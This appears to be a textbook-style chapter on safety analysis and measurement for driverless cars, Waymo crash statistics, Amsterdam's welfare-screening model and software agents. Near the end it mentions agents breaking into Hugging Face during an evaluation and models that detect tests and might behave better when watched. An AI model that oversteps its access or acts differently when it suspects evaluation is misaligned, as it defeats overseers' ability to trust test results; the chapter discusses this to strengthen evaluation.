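ISO 26262 also leaves out a large class of dangers that arise without any fault in the system. For example, a camera may work perfectly while the software classifies a man in a dark coat as a shadow. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers these dangers. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the technical rules for approving fully automated vehicles, makes the same distinction between "functional safety", which concerns malfunctions, and "operational safety", which concerns missed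 detections, fog and foreseeable misuse. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) concludes that the two ISO standards together are insufficient from Level 3 upward, where the driving depends on machine learning.

### Unsafe actions with no failed part

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed, starts with how a system is controlled rather than with its individual parts. It assumes that accidents can come from interactions between components "none of which may have failed" (*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, 2025).

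Suppose a robotaxi has stopped at a crossing because it cannot determine whether a man at the kerb wants to cross. It sends the remote centre a request to proceed. The EU rules allow remote staff to confirm a manoeuvre that a stationary car proposes, but not to drive the car.

The analysis has four steps. The team first names the losses it wants to prevent (death and injury) and the hazard that leads to them (a car moving into space that a person occupies). It then draws the control structure: the remote employee instructs the driving software, the software commands the motor and brakes, and camera images travel back. In the third step, it asks how each control action could be unsafe, which can happen in four ways, shown here for the employee's confirmation.

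| How the action can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The car waits at an empty crossing and blocks an ambulance |
| Someone gives it when it is dangerous | The employee confirms while a child stands too close to the bonnet for the cameras |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The crossing is empty in the employee's picture, but a woman has stepped out by the time the signal arrives |
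| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The car pauses halfway, and the old confirmation lets it start again |

Finally, the team works out how each unsafe action could happen. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) distinguishes cases in which the controller issues an unsafe action from cases in which the action is safe but the system does not receive it or carry it out properly. In the example of the woman, the camera worked, the network delay was normal and the employee judged the picture correctly, so a list of broken parts would not include this accident. The remedy is a constraint on the whole arrangement, under which a confirmation expires after one second and the car checks the crossing again just before it moves.

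STPA is a worst-case analysis that gives no probabilities, so it cannot rank 200 scenarios or show that the total risk is acceptable. It also depends on the diagram, and a team that forgets to draw the remote centre will miss all four rows. Severity and exposure ratings help with the ranking, so it makes sense to use both methods. According to *RL-STPA* (2026), the steps of STPA map clearly onto engineered components, but analysts have to reinterpret them when the controller is a trained neural network, because nobody wrote down the rule it follows. The results are still useful for choosing what to test. *UniSTPA* (2025) describes earlier work by Khastgir and colleagues, who used an extended form of STPA to generate test scenarios for automated driving.

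### Building a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For a driverless car, it explains why the hazard analyses and test records, which can fill thousands of pages, justify putting the car on the road. The leading standard for driverless vehicles is UL 4600, from an American standards body. According to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), the current edition covers lorries as well as cars and other products that operate without human supervision.

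UL 4600 contains criteria for judging whether a safety case is acceptable, including lists of topics the design team should consider. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* describes these requirements as necessary "but possibly not sufficient", and UL expects design teams to extend the lists. A company could therefore work through the whole standard and still miss a hazard specific to the city where it operates.

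A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, the evidence consists of records, and the argument explains why the records support the claim. Engineers break a broad claim into narrower ones until each is specific enough to test. For a robotaxi, the broad claim might be that the car is safe enough to carry passengers without a driver in one district. A narrower claim is that the car does not put people on marked crossings at unreasonable risk, which could be supported by the four claims below. The figures are invented.

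| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects anyone on the crossing, or about to step onto it, from 28 metres | This is farther than the car needs to stop | 40,000 recorded encounters, by day and night, including children and wheelchair users |
| The car stops before the crossing | From 50 km/h on a dry road it needs 23 metres | 600 track stops with worn brakes and a full load |
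| The car slows down if a parked van hides the kerb | It never goes faster than it can stop within the space it sees | 5,000 simulated approaches, 200 of them repeated on a track |
| One fault does not prevent a stop | A second braking circuit takes over | Tests in which engineers disable one part at a time |

The 23 metres are the sum of the car's reaction and braking distances. At 50 km/h the car covers 13.9 metres a second, so it travels 7 metres during a reaction time of half a second. Braking at 6 metres per second squared takes another 13.9² ÷ (2 × 6), or 16 metres.

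A good reviewer looks for ways the argument could fail even if every record is genuine. For example, the 40,000 encounters might include only 30 wheelchair users, or all the night recordings might come from well-lit streets. The people who ran the tests are poorly placed to notice such gaps. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes how the robotaxi company Waymo handles this. Certified safety experts who did not develop or run the test methods write the safety case, and another internal reviewer then checks it for bias.

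All of these people work for Waymo, so outside review matters too. CleanTechnica's *Safety audit of Waymo comes to some surprising findings* (2025) reports that Waymo was the first company in its field to obtain complete third-party audits of its safety case and remote assistance programmes. Such audits are useful, but they check how the company builds its argument and do not independently test the car. The public usually sees less than an auditor does. Aurora, another developer, has published the structure of its safety case, but *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) notes that the published version gives no evidence for the claims.

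### How the operational design domain limits the claim

The stopping distance of 23 metres holds only on a dry road. If rain cuts the braking to 4 metres per second squared, the car needs 31 metres, three more than its detection range, and the argument about the crossing no longer holds. The company can limit the operational design domain to dry weather, or make the car slow to 45 km/h in the rain, which cuts the stopping distance to about 26 metres. Slowing down helps only if the sensors still have a range of 28 metres in rain, which the company would have to test separately.

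Limiting the car to dry weather makes the claim about the crossing easier to support, but it requires a new claim about what the car does if rain starts mid-trip. Under the EU rules, the manufacturer sets the operating conditions and the car must recognise them, including rain, fog, light, time of day and lane markings. The car must also anticipate leaving those conditions and bring itself to a safe stop at the boundary. The safety case therefore needs evidence that the car detects rain in time and finds a suitable place to stop.

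The same set of conditions can carry different risks in different places. Favarò and colleagues give the example of a permitted range of rainfall that one city experiences differently from another. When Waymo approves a new release, it can limit the total mileage, divide the miles among cities and introduce the software to part of the fleet first. These limits reduce the harm that a wrong safety prediction could cause, but they do not make the prediction more accurate.

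### Choosing the standard of safety

A safety case has to define "safe enough". Britain's law commissions consulted on three possible standards, as the British government recounts in *Automated vehicles* (2026): as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. All respondents wanted driverless cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer.

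A careful and competent driver is a stricter benchmark than an average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The British government proposed the stricter benchmark in June 2026. Some respondents to its earlier call for evidence thought it too low for machines that never get drunk, while companies objected that nobody had defined a higher benchmark in measurable terms. The proposed benchmark is also hard to measure, because accident statistics do not identify careful drivers. The British draft therefore describes behaviours, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to road conditions. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete reference, a driver good enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

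UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted similar requirements in June. Driverless cars must drive at least as well as a competent human driver, and manufacturers must show that the cars pose no unreasonable risk. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance that would let each manufacturer explain how it applies the comparison and treats no single approach as better. This flexibility accommodates different designs, but it also lets a company choose the comparison that suits its car.

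"No unreasonable risk" can mean two things. The EU rules define an unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk above that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Engineers can also apply the test to each scenario separately, so that good performance on motorways cannot make up for bad performance at crossings. These invented figures for injuries per 100 million miles show why the choice matters.

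| Situation | Average driver | Careful and competent driver | Robotaxi, first release | Robotaxi, second release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions with vehicles | 60 | 36 | 36 | 20 |
| Pedestrians by day | 10 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Pedestrians at night | 7 | 3 | 12 | 12 |
| **Total** | **77** | **45** | **52** | **36** |

The first release is safer overall than the average driver but not the careful one. The second is safer overall than both, yet it injures pedestrians at night four times as often as a careful driver would. It would therefore pass an overall comparison with either driver but fail a test that required it to be safe enough in each scenario separately.

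Supporters of the overall comparison can point out that the second release injures 41 fewer people per 100 million miles than average drivers do. They can also object that any car will fail somewhere if an assessor divides its driving into enough scenarios. The reply is that the five extra people injured at night, compared with average drivers, gain nothing from safer motorways and never agreed to the exchange. The company could avoid this exchange by limiting the second release's operational design domain to daytime until it has fixed the fault. It seems best to require a good total and also to set limits for a short list of serious scenarios, chosen before anyone sees the results.

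Favarò and colleagues likewise argue that developers need not choose between judging totals and judging single events. Waymo weighs twelve criteria together, including ones on cybersecurity, pedestrians, and cars that stop where they should not. No criterion automatically outranks the others, though a single event has blocked a release. The paper gives no numerical targets, so outsiders cannot check how strict Waymo is.

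A comparison with human drivers may also be too lenient when a further improvement would be cheap. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) lists several grounds for accepting risk under ISO 21448. One of them, ALARP, requires a company to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. If a $200 sensor would prevent most night-time injuries, the company would have to fit it even if its cars were already safer than the average human driver.

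### Why test driving cannot settle rare harms

*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) showed why driving the cars and counting deaths does not work as a way to prove these claims. Suppose the chance of a death in any one mile is r. The chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e⁻ʳⁿ when r is tiny. The 95% upper confidence bound on r is the rate at which that record would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting e⁻ʳⁿ equal to 0.05 gives rn = −ln 0.05, or about 3, so the upper bound after n miles without a death is about 3/n.

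American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show that they do no worse, robotaxis would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death (3 ÷ 0.0000000109). Kalra and Paddock calculated that this would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, instead of only showing that it is below a limit, would take 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are far more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that robotaxis do no worse on injuries.

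Fleets have grown since 2016, and Waymo had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026. Researchers can learn a good deal about a fleet's effects by later comparing such mileage with human driving. But the company accumulated those miles after release and over several years. The formula also assumes that the car and its surroundings stay the same. A major software update or a new city breaks that assumption, so strictly speaking, the count of miles has to restart with every new release.

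*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message on a mailing list for safety engineers, objects to Kalra and Paddock that nobody in practice starts from complete ignorance. Developers take many precautions, and the useful question is how much the driving adds to the confidence they already had. Suppose the car is either good, with 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, or bad, with 5. Engineers who were 90% sure it was good would be almost 99% sure after 50 million miles without a death. Engineers who started at 50% would reach only 90% after the same miles. The author accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the result depends heavily on the earlier confidence. That confidence has to come from the hazard analysis and the rest of the safety case.

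### Simulation and near misses

Companies make up for the lack of data on deaths by measuring events that happen more often. Suppose a test car has one near miss every 10,000 miles. The precision formula is the same, so 96 near misses are enough to measure their rate to within 20%, and the car will have that many after about a million miles. When a safety driver takes over, engineers can also replay the moment in simulation to see whether the car would have hit anything.

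Waymo combines real collisions, simulated ones and near misses into a predicted collision rate, broken down by severity, and compares it with an adjusted human rate. It also simulates conflicts that other road users start, such as a driver running a red light, and compares the car with a model of a sober driver who is watching the danger, which is a higher standard than the average driver.

Near misses help predict deaths only if the ratio between the two stays roughly constant, and it might not. A car that brakes hard for every plastic bag will have many near misses and few deaths, while a car that cannot recognise a person lying in the road may have hardly any near misses, because it will drive on without braking. Engineers should therefore check separately for serious accidents that come without warning.

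Simulation also relies on the assumptions that simulated pedestrians behave like real ones, that simulated sensors fail in rain as real ones do, and that the mix of scenarios resembles real streets. Even a billion simulated miles will not include a situation the engineers never thought of, such as a man carrying a mirror across the road. A company can check some of these assumptions by repeating simulated manoeuvres on a track and comparing the stopping points, but a match on dry asphalt does not validate the simulator for ice. The UN rules require virtual tests to meet strict credibility criteria. A June 2026 proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) would add a duty to document each simulation tool's scope and limits.

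### What carries over to software agents

The analysis of control actions also works well for software agents. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) counts agents built on language models among the possible controllers, alongside people, teams and ordinary programs. Suppose a firm tells its agent to free up disk space, and the agent deletes a folder that nobody has opened for a year but that holds the only copy of the tax records. The agent followed its instruction and the storage system carried out the agent's command, so no part failed. The analysis would lead the firm to add a constraint, such as keeping deleted files for 30 days.

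Safety cases carry over too, although the claims differ. A company can make an inability argument, which is that the agent lacks the skill to cause a certain harm. The UK AI Security Institute has published a template for this argument, which *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) cites. The argument weakens as agents become more capable, and the company then has to rely on the controls around the agent. Tests need controls too, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during an internal evaluation.

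An agent can't be confined to familiar conditions as naturally as a driverless car can be confined to a district with dry roads. Its owner can limit its tools, accounts, spending and running time, and should enforce those limits outside the model, where the agent cannot change them. The limits control what the agent can reach but not what it will encounter, because any email may contain a request no tester anticipated. The safety claim should therefore include the permissions it depends on, and it no longer holds once a customer loosens them.

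If an agent completes 3,000 test tasks without a serious violation, the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate of serious violations is about one in 1,000. At a million tasks a day, that rate would still allow 1,000 serious violations daily. The bound also holds only if the agent behaves in use as it did in the test.

This assumption is doubtful for agents. Evaluations in 2026 found that leading models often write in their reasoning that they suspect they are being tested. Recognising a test does not prove that an agent behaves differently because of it, but evaluators can no longer assume that it behaves the same. Suppose an agent recognises 99% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, but commits a violation in 1% of the tasks it believes are real. Only 30 of the 3,000 test tasks would show its ordinary behaviour. About three times out of four, the evaluators would see no violation and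 would report an upper bound of 0.1%, a tenth of the true rate.

Volkswagen created a similar problem when it programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. Investigators exposed the deception by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. Evaluators of agents can likewise build tests from records of real work, and can compare runs in which an agent voices suspicion that it is being tested with runs in which it does not. But an agent may recognise a test without writing that down, so its silence is weak evidence that it suspected nothing. Until evaluators have a better way to tell whether an agent has recognised a test, a safety case should rely more on what the agent's permissions prevent it from doing than on how well it behaved in tests.

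## Measuring the actual impact in use

A safety case includes a prediction of how a system will behave, which someone has to compare with what happens once the system is in use. The basic tool for this comparison is the rate ratio. The analyst picks an outcome, such as crashes with injuries, and a unit of exposure, such as miles driven, then divides the number of events by the exposure to get the system's rate. Dividing that rate by the same rate for a baseline, such as human drivers in the same city, gives the ratio. A ratio of 0.5 means the system had half as many events as the baseline for the same amount of use.

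Robotaxis are the easiest case to study because American companies have to report crashes to the federal government and Waymo also publishes its mileage. But the result still depends heavily on what the analyst counts as a crash.

### From crash reports to a rate ratio

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, published it in July 2026.

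Robotaxi crash records include minor incidents that records of human crashes often leave out. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, required companies to report even trivial contacts. One report describes a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Human drivers generally have to tell the police only about crashes that cause injuries or damage above a threshold, which is $1,000 in California and Texas. Many don't report even those, and IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts the share of unreported human crashes at around half.

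To make the records comparable, the researchers first merged duplicates, which reduced 1,692 records from all companies to 977 incidents. They then removed incidents that happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash, along with two that had incomplete descriptions, which left 736. For each, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 incidents, and 64 of those involved a Waymo car with no human driver on board.

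Waymo's cars had 64 crashes in the 49.96 million miles they drove without a driver in this period, or 1.28 per million miles. The researchers took the human baseline from police records for the same urban areas and years, leaving out freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not yet use. Human drivers had 901,525 crashes in 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower (1.28 ÷ 4.06 = 0.32).

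Both rates count vehicles, so a collision between two cars counts twice in the human figures. Waymo warns that published statistics often count collisions instead. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a fleet with the lower figure would make the fleet look nearly 1.8 times as dangerous as it is.

With only 64 crashes, chance also matters, since a fleet with the same underlying risk could easily have had 55 or 75. An approximate 95% interval allows for this. The standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm is √(1/64 + 1/901,525), or 0.125, nearly all of it from the 64 crashes. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.245, and e^0.245 is 1.28 (coincidentally the same as Waymo's crash rate). Dividing and multiplying the unrounded ratio, 0.3155, by 1.28 gives an interval of 0.25 to 0.40, which matches the published one. The reduction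 was therefore probably between 60% and 75%.

The interval accounts only for chance, and the choice of which incidents to count matters more. The table below includes results, calculated from the researchers' counts, for two definitions they did not use: every incident in the reports, and only the clear "yes" cases.

| What counts as a Waymo crash | Crashes | Per million miles | Human rate | Difference |
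|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every incident left after the clean-up | 372 | 7.45 | 4.06 | 83% more |
| Reportable to police, "yes" or "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% fewer |
| Reportable to police, "yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 4.06 | 88% fewer |
| "Yes" or "maybe", with a known injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% fewer |

It would be unfair to compare every Waymo incident, including scrapes, with only the human crashes serious enough to involve the police. That comparison would use the same reports as a fair one, but it would suggest that Waymo crashes far more often than people do.

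Teoh and colleagues checked their judgements by looking for signs of police involvement in the federal reports. They found them in 68% of the "yes" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the rest, and concluded that their count was, if anything, too high. But the last group is very large, so even 16% of it is many incidents. If Waymo's driverless incidents followed the same pattern, the police were involved in about 83 of the 372, and counting those would give a reduction of 59%. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because police may also turn up when a car with nobody at the wheel attracts attention.

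Another weakness is that the companies write the descriptions. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had a language model apply a similar test to descriptions in the federal reports. The model rated 18% of the crashes in which an airbag went off as not reportable, and none of those descriptions mentioned the airbag. Teoh and colleagues avoided this error by counting every recorded airbag deployment as reportable, but they could not recover other facts that a company left out.

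Results for single cities are less certain. Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 71% below in Los Angeles and 35% below in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but Waymo had only two crashes there in 555,000 miles, compared with an expected 1.9 for human drivers over the same distance. The 95% interval for the ratio of Waymo's rate to the human rate in Austin runs from about 0.13 to 3.7, so the cars could have been much safer than people or much more dangerous. Waymo had driven 21 million miles there by June 2026, and its own figures now show 84% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark.

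Streetsblog (2026) suggests that San Francisco's smaller reduction may reflect inconsistencies in what people report to the police. The choice of area may also matter, because the figure for human drivers covers Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo drove mostly within the city.

### Why Waymo's own figures look better

Waymo reports that over 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its vehicles had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death. The IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues reports a 68% reduction, which differs from Waymo's 82% mostly because it is for a different outcome. For injury crashes alone, the study found a reduction of 81%. However, the two analyses start from very different crash rates.

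| | IIHS | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 50 million, to December 2024 | 271 million, to June 2026 |
| Waymo injury crashes per million miles | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Human injury crashes per million miles | 1.49 | 3.77 |
| Reduction | 81% | 82% |
| Area for the human baseline | Whole urban areas | Counties that Waymo serves, weighted by where its cars drive |
| Treatment of unreported human crashes | Drops Waymo crashes that people would not report | Raises the human rate |

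Waymo's crash rate is higher in its own figures than in the IIHS researchers' figures because the company counts every crash in which someone alleged an injury. The researchers left out cases they thought most people would not report, such as when someone complained of pain but then left the scene.

Waymo divides the police-reported human crash rate by 0.68 because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles and the reduction would be 74%. The 32% is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ between cities.

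Both analyses exclude freeways, but Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. This produces a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, compared with Teoh and colleagues' figure of 1.27 for the wider urban area. Removing the correction for unreported crashes lowers Waymo's figure only to 4.56, so most of the remaining difference probably reflects crowded city streets. Matching by district is right in principle, because comparing a fleet that works downtown with drivers in the suburbs would be unfair. However, it makes the result depend on a model that the company chose, although Waymo publishes the data outsiders need to test it.

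Neither analysis adjusts for time of day, because the available human mileage data are not broken down by hour. In the IIHS study, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. That may be only because robotaxis do more of their driving at night, when the roads are more dangerous.

Waymo has an interest in the result, so the IIHS study is valuable as a check on Waymo's methods. It is a weaker check on the data, because both analyses rely on Waymo's mileage and crash reports. Insurance claims are another source of data. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study in which Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers overall, and 86% and 90% fewer than people driving the newest cars. Waymo also took part in that study, but claims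 do not depend on whether anyone called the police.

Critics also question the baseline. Teoh and colleagues accept that a robotaxi can be safer than the average driver and still not be safe, but Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Analysts also object that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The results therefore provide little evidence about safety on country roads, and none about other companies' cars.

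Those other companies publish little or no mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. Jang compares the mix of crash types instead. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up less than half as large a share of crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers. Driverless cars rear-ended another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were rear-ended, while for human drivers the two numbers are equal. This method cannot show whether a company's cars crash more often overall, and 79% of the driverless crashes in Jang's sample involved Waymo, so the results mostly reflect Waymo's cars.

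### What the data show about deaths

In the IIHS study, Waymo had no fatal crashes, but this is weak evidence. Human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. A fleet with the same rate would average 1.1 fatal crashes per 50 million miles, and would have none over that distance about a third of the time (e^−1.1 ≈ 0.33).

At the same human rate, six would be expected over 271 million miles. Waymo does not publish fatal crashes separately, because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result. It includes them under "serious injury or worse", where its figures imply three crashes, compared with an expected 58. That count could still rise, because Waymo leaves a crash in an "unknown" category until it has the police report.

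Three crashes instead of 58 is strong evidence of a large reduction in this category, with a 95% interval of roughly 85% to 99%, but it does not establish whether deaths are also reduced. If all three crashes had been fatal, a fleet as deadly as human drivers would still have that few fatal crashes about 15% of the time. Waymo's mileage is now close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure assumed no deaths and a car that never changed.

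Waymo also points to a simulation of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it took the place of the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it took the place of the other driver. These results are encouraging, but simulating past crashes cannot reveal the kinds of fatal crash that only a driverless car would cause.

### Effects that a crash rate misses

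Teoh and colleagues counted 64 Waymo crashes, and in 31 of them the Waymo car was empty. An empty car has no occupants to injure, which lowers the injury rate even if the car drives no better. Jang found that 28% of driverless cars' crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of human drivers' crashes. For occupied driverless cars, the figure was 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle are also down by 82%. This suggests that most of the improvement is real.

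Empty cars also add traffic. In *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) reports that Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, 47.9% of them without a passenger, up from 41.1% the previous quarter. Collisions of any severity fell from 291 to 201, but the size of the improvement depends on the unit of exposure. The second-quarter rates below follow from Hubbard's percentage changes.

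| Collisions | Second quarter | Third quarter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per million miles | 10.3 | 6.0 | −41% |
| Per million miles with a passenger | 17.5 | 11.6 | −34% |
| Per 100,000 rides | 6.9 | 4.9 | −29% |

Empty miles improve the rate per mile but carry no one, which also affects the comparison with human drivers. At the third-quarter share of empty miles, Waymo drives 1.92 miles for every mile with a passenger. If each of those miles carries 18% of the human risk of an injury crash, a passenger mile carries 1.92 × 18%, or about 34%. For someone who would otherwise have driven their own car, the reduction is closer to 66% than 82%. It is larger for someone who would have taken a taxi, because taxis also drive empty between fares.

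How much a robotaxi service can increase total driving before it causes more crashes overall depends on what its rides replace. Waymo argues that the increase would have to exceed 80% for its service, but no single figure fits every mix of rides. Robotaxis can add many miles and still reduce crashes if their passengers would otherwise have driven. If passengers would otherwise have walked or taken a bus that runs anyway, every robotaxi mile is extra traffic, which will cause some crashes.

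Crash data also leave out effects that don't involve a collision. A robotaxi that blocks a lane appears in the data only if someone hits it, and one that illegally passes a school bus without hitting a child still adds to the company's crash-free mileage. Hubbard reports 161,824 stops in California in the third quarter in which remote staff helped a car, or about four per 100 rides. That total counts a five-second pause in a side street the same as a ten-minute stop outside a fire station. *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (Turnbull, 2026) mentions reports of Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses, entered active crime scenes and stranded passengers in floodwater.

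A city can measure some of these effects itself. It could compare the location records of fire engines and buses with those of stationary robotaxis, and add up the minutes of delay. It would need a baseline here too, because delivery vans also block lanes.

### Comparing groups with the impact ratio

For a benefit-decision system, the natural unit of exposure is a decision. Analysts often compare groups using the **impact ratio**, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. "Selection" usually means the favourable outcome, such as a job interview or a granted claim. US employment regulators traditionally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, and New York City's audit law for hiring software also uses the impact ratio.

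In the earlier housing example, the program grants 7,920 of 8,000 valid claims (99%) from people with a steady salary and 1,880 of 2,000 (94%) from people with irregular earnings. The impact ratio is 94 ÷ 99 = 0.95, which is well above 0.8. But the program wrongly refuses 6% of valid claims from people with irregular earnings, six times the 1% rate for people with a steady salary. When almost everyone gets the favourable outcome, the impact ratio can make a serious disparity look trivial, so an analyst should also compare refusal rates.

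The impact ratio also does not measure whether decisions are correct. The example assumes that the department knows which claims are valid. In practice, it would have to re-examine a random sample of both refusals and grants to find out, because appeals reveal only the mistakes that claimants notice and have the energy to contest.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check pilot

Amsterdam did much of this work for Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. Investigators could demand bank statements or visit an applicant's home, but the model itself did not refuse anyone. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city wanted to investigate fewer people, find a higher proportion of errors and save €2.4 million a year. The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant,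 such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares the original model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, using figures the city supplied.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
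| Share wrongly flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The favourable outcome here is not being flagged, which was the result for 65.42% of Dutch applicants and 46.96% of non-Dutch applicants, an impact ratio of 0.72. Non-Dutch applicants also did worse on both measures that divide wrong flags by the number of people. But a larger share of the flags on Dutch applicants were wrong.

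The measures disagree because investigators considered a different share of each group's applications worth pursuing. The figures imply about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for the others. When those shares differ, a model that makes mistakes cannot equalise every measure at once. The shares may not reflect real differences in behaviour, because the investigators may have been biased.

The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. It ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and investigators re-examined the flagged cases without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. The city then retrained it, giving different weights to Western and non-Western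 cases, and this gap almost disappeared.

It also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do before automating a decision. The caseworkers had a different bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

The live pilot in mid-2023 covered nearly 1,600 applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias also reversed. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. The city ended the project in November 2023, after spending an estimated €500,000 plus €35,000 for a consultancy.

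Part of the failure comes from the training data. More than half of its cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold for a flag was too low for ordinary applicants and that the city could easily have raised it. The reversed bias is harder to explain and may be partly due to chance. In an invented example with 800 men and 800 women, the model wrongly flags 120 men and 146 women. The women's rate is 1.22 times the men's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.98 to 1.52, so a pilot of this size could barely distinguish a 22% difference from none.

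The pilot also seems to have lacked a proper baseline. Lighthouse Reports states that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, which left the city unable to compare the two, but the Pulitzer Center's article says that a human reviewed the same applications. *Researchworthiness*, the official Algorithm Register entry for Smart Check, may reconcile these accounts, since it describes a plan in which an employee checked the model's label after the model assigned it. This check protects applicants from some errors, but it does not show whom the employee would have flagged without the model. A better pilot would have sent a random share of applications to caseworkers alone. Investigators who did not know which route an application had taken could then have examined a sample from each route, including applications that nobody had flagged.

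When Amsterdam stopped the pilot, it went back to caseworkers whose bias it had measured but not corrected. The baseline still matters after a system is stopped, because whatever replaces the system can have flaws too.

The city's Participation Council, which includes welfare recipients, objected that using an algorithm on everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Better measurement would not have resolved this objection, because it would apply even if the algorithm's error rates were equal.

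### Software agents have logs but no common yardstick

Software agents can leave much better records than caseworkers or drivers, because a firm can log every command, message and file change. A log shows what an agent did, but the firm also needs a unit of exposure and a baseline to judge the agent's impact, and there is no agreement on either.

Suppose a firm replaces an agent with a newer version and counts how often each wrongly deletes a file. Each version completes 10,000 tasks. The old one takes 200,000 actions and 2,000 hours, while the new one takes 600,000 smaller actions and 1,000 hours. The figures are invented.

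| Wrong deletions | Old agent | New agent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 20 | 30 | +50% |
| Per 1,000 tasks | 2 | 3 | +50% |
| Per 100,000 actions | 10 | 5 | −50% |
| Per 100 hours of running time | 1 | 3 | +200% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise that a new agent makes half as many errors per action, even if it destroys more files doing the same work because it takes many more actions. Tasks are probably the best general unit for counting errors, because the firm wants completed work. But tasks can range from renaming a file to rebuilding a database, so the analyst has to compare tasks of similar difficulty and risk. For actions that are hard to undo, such as payments, the firm should also count errors per payment.

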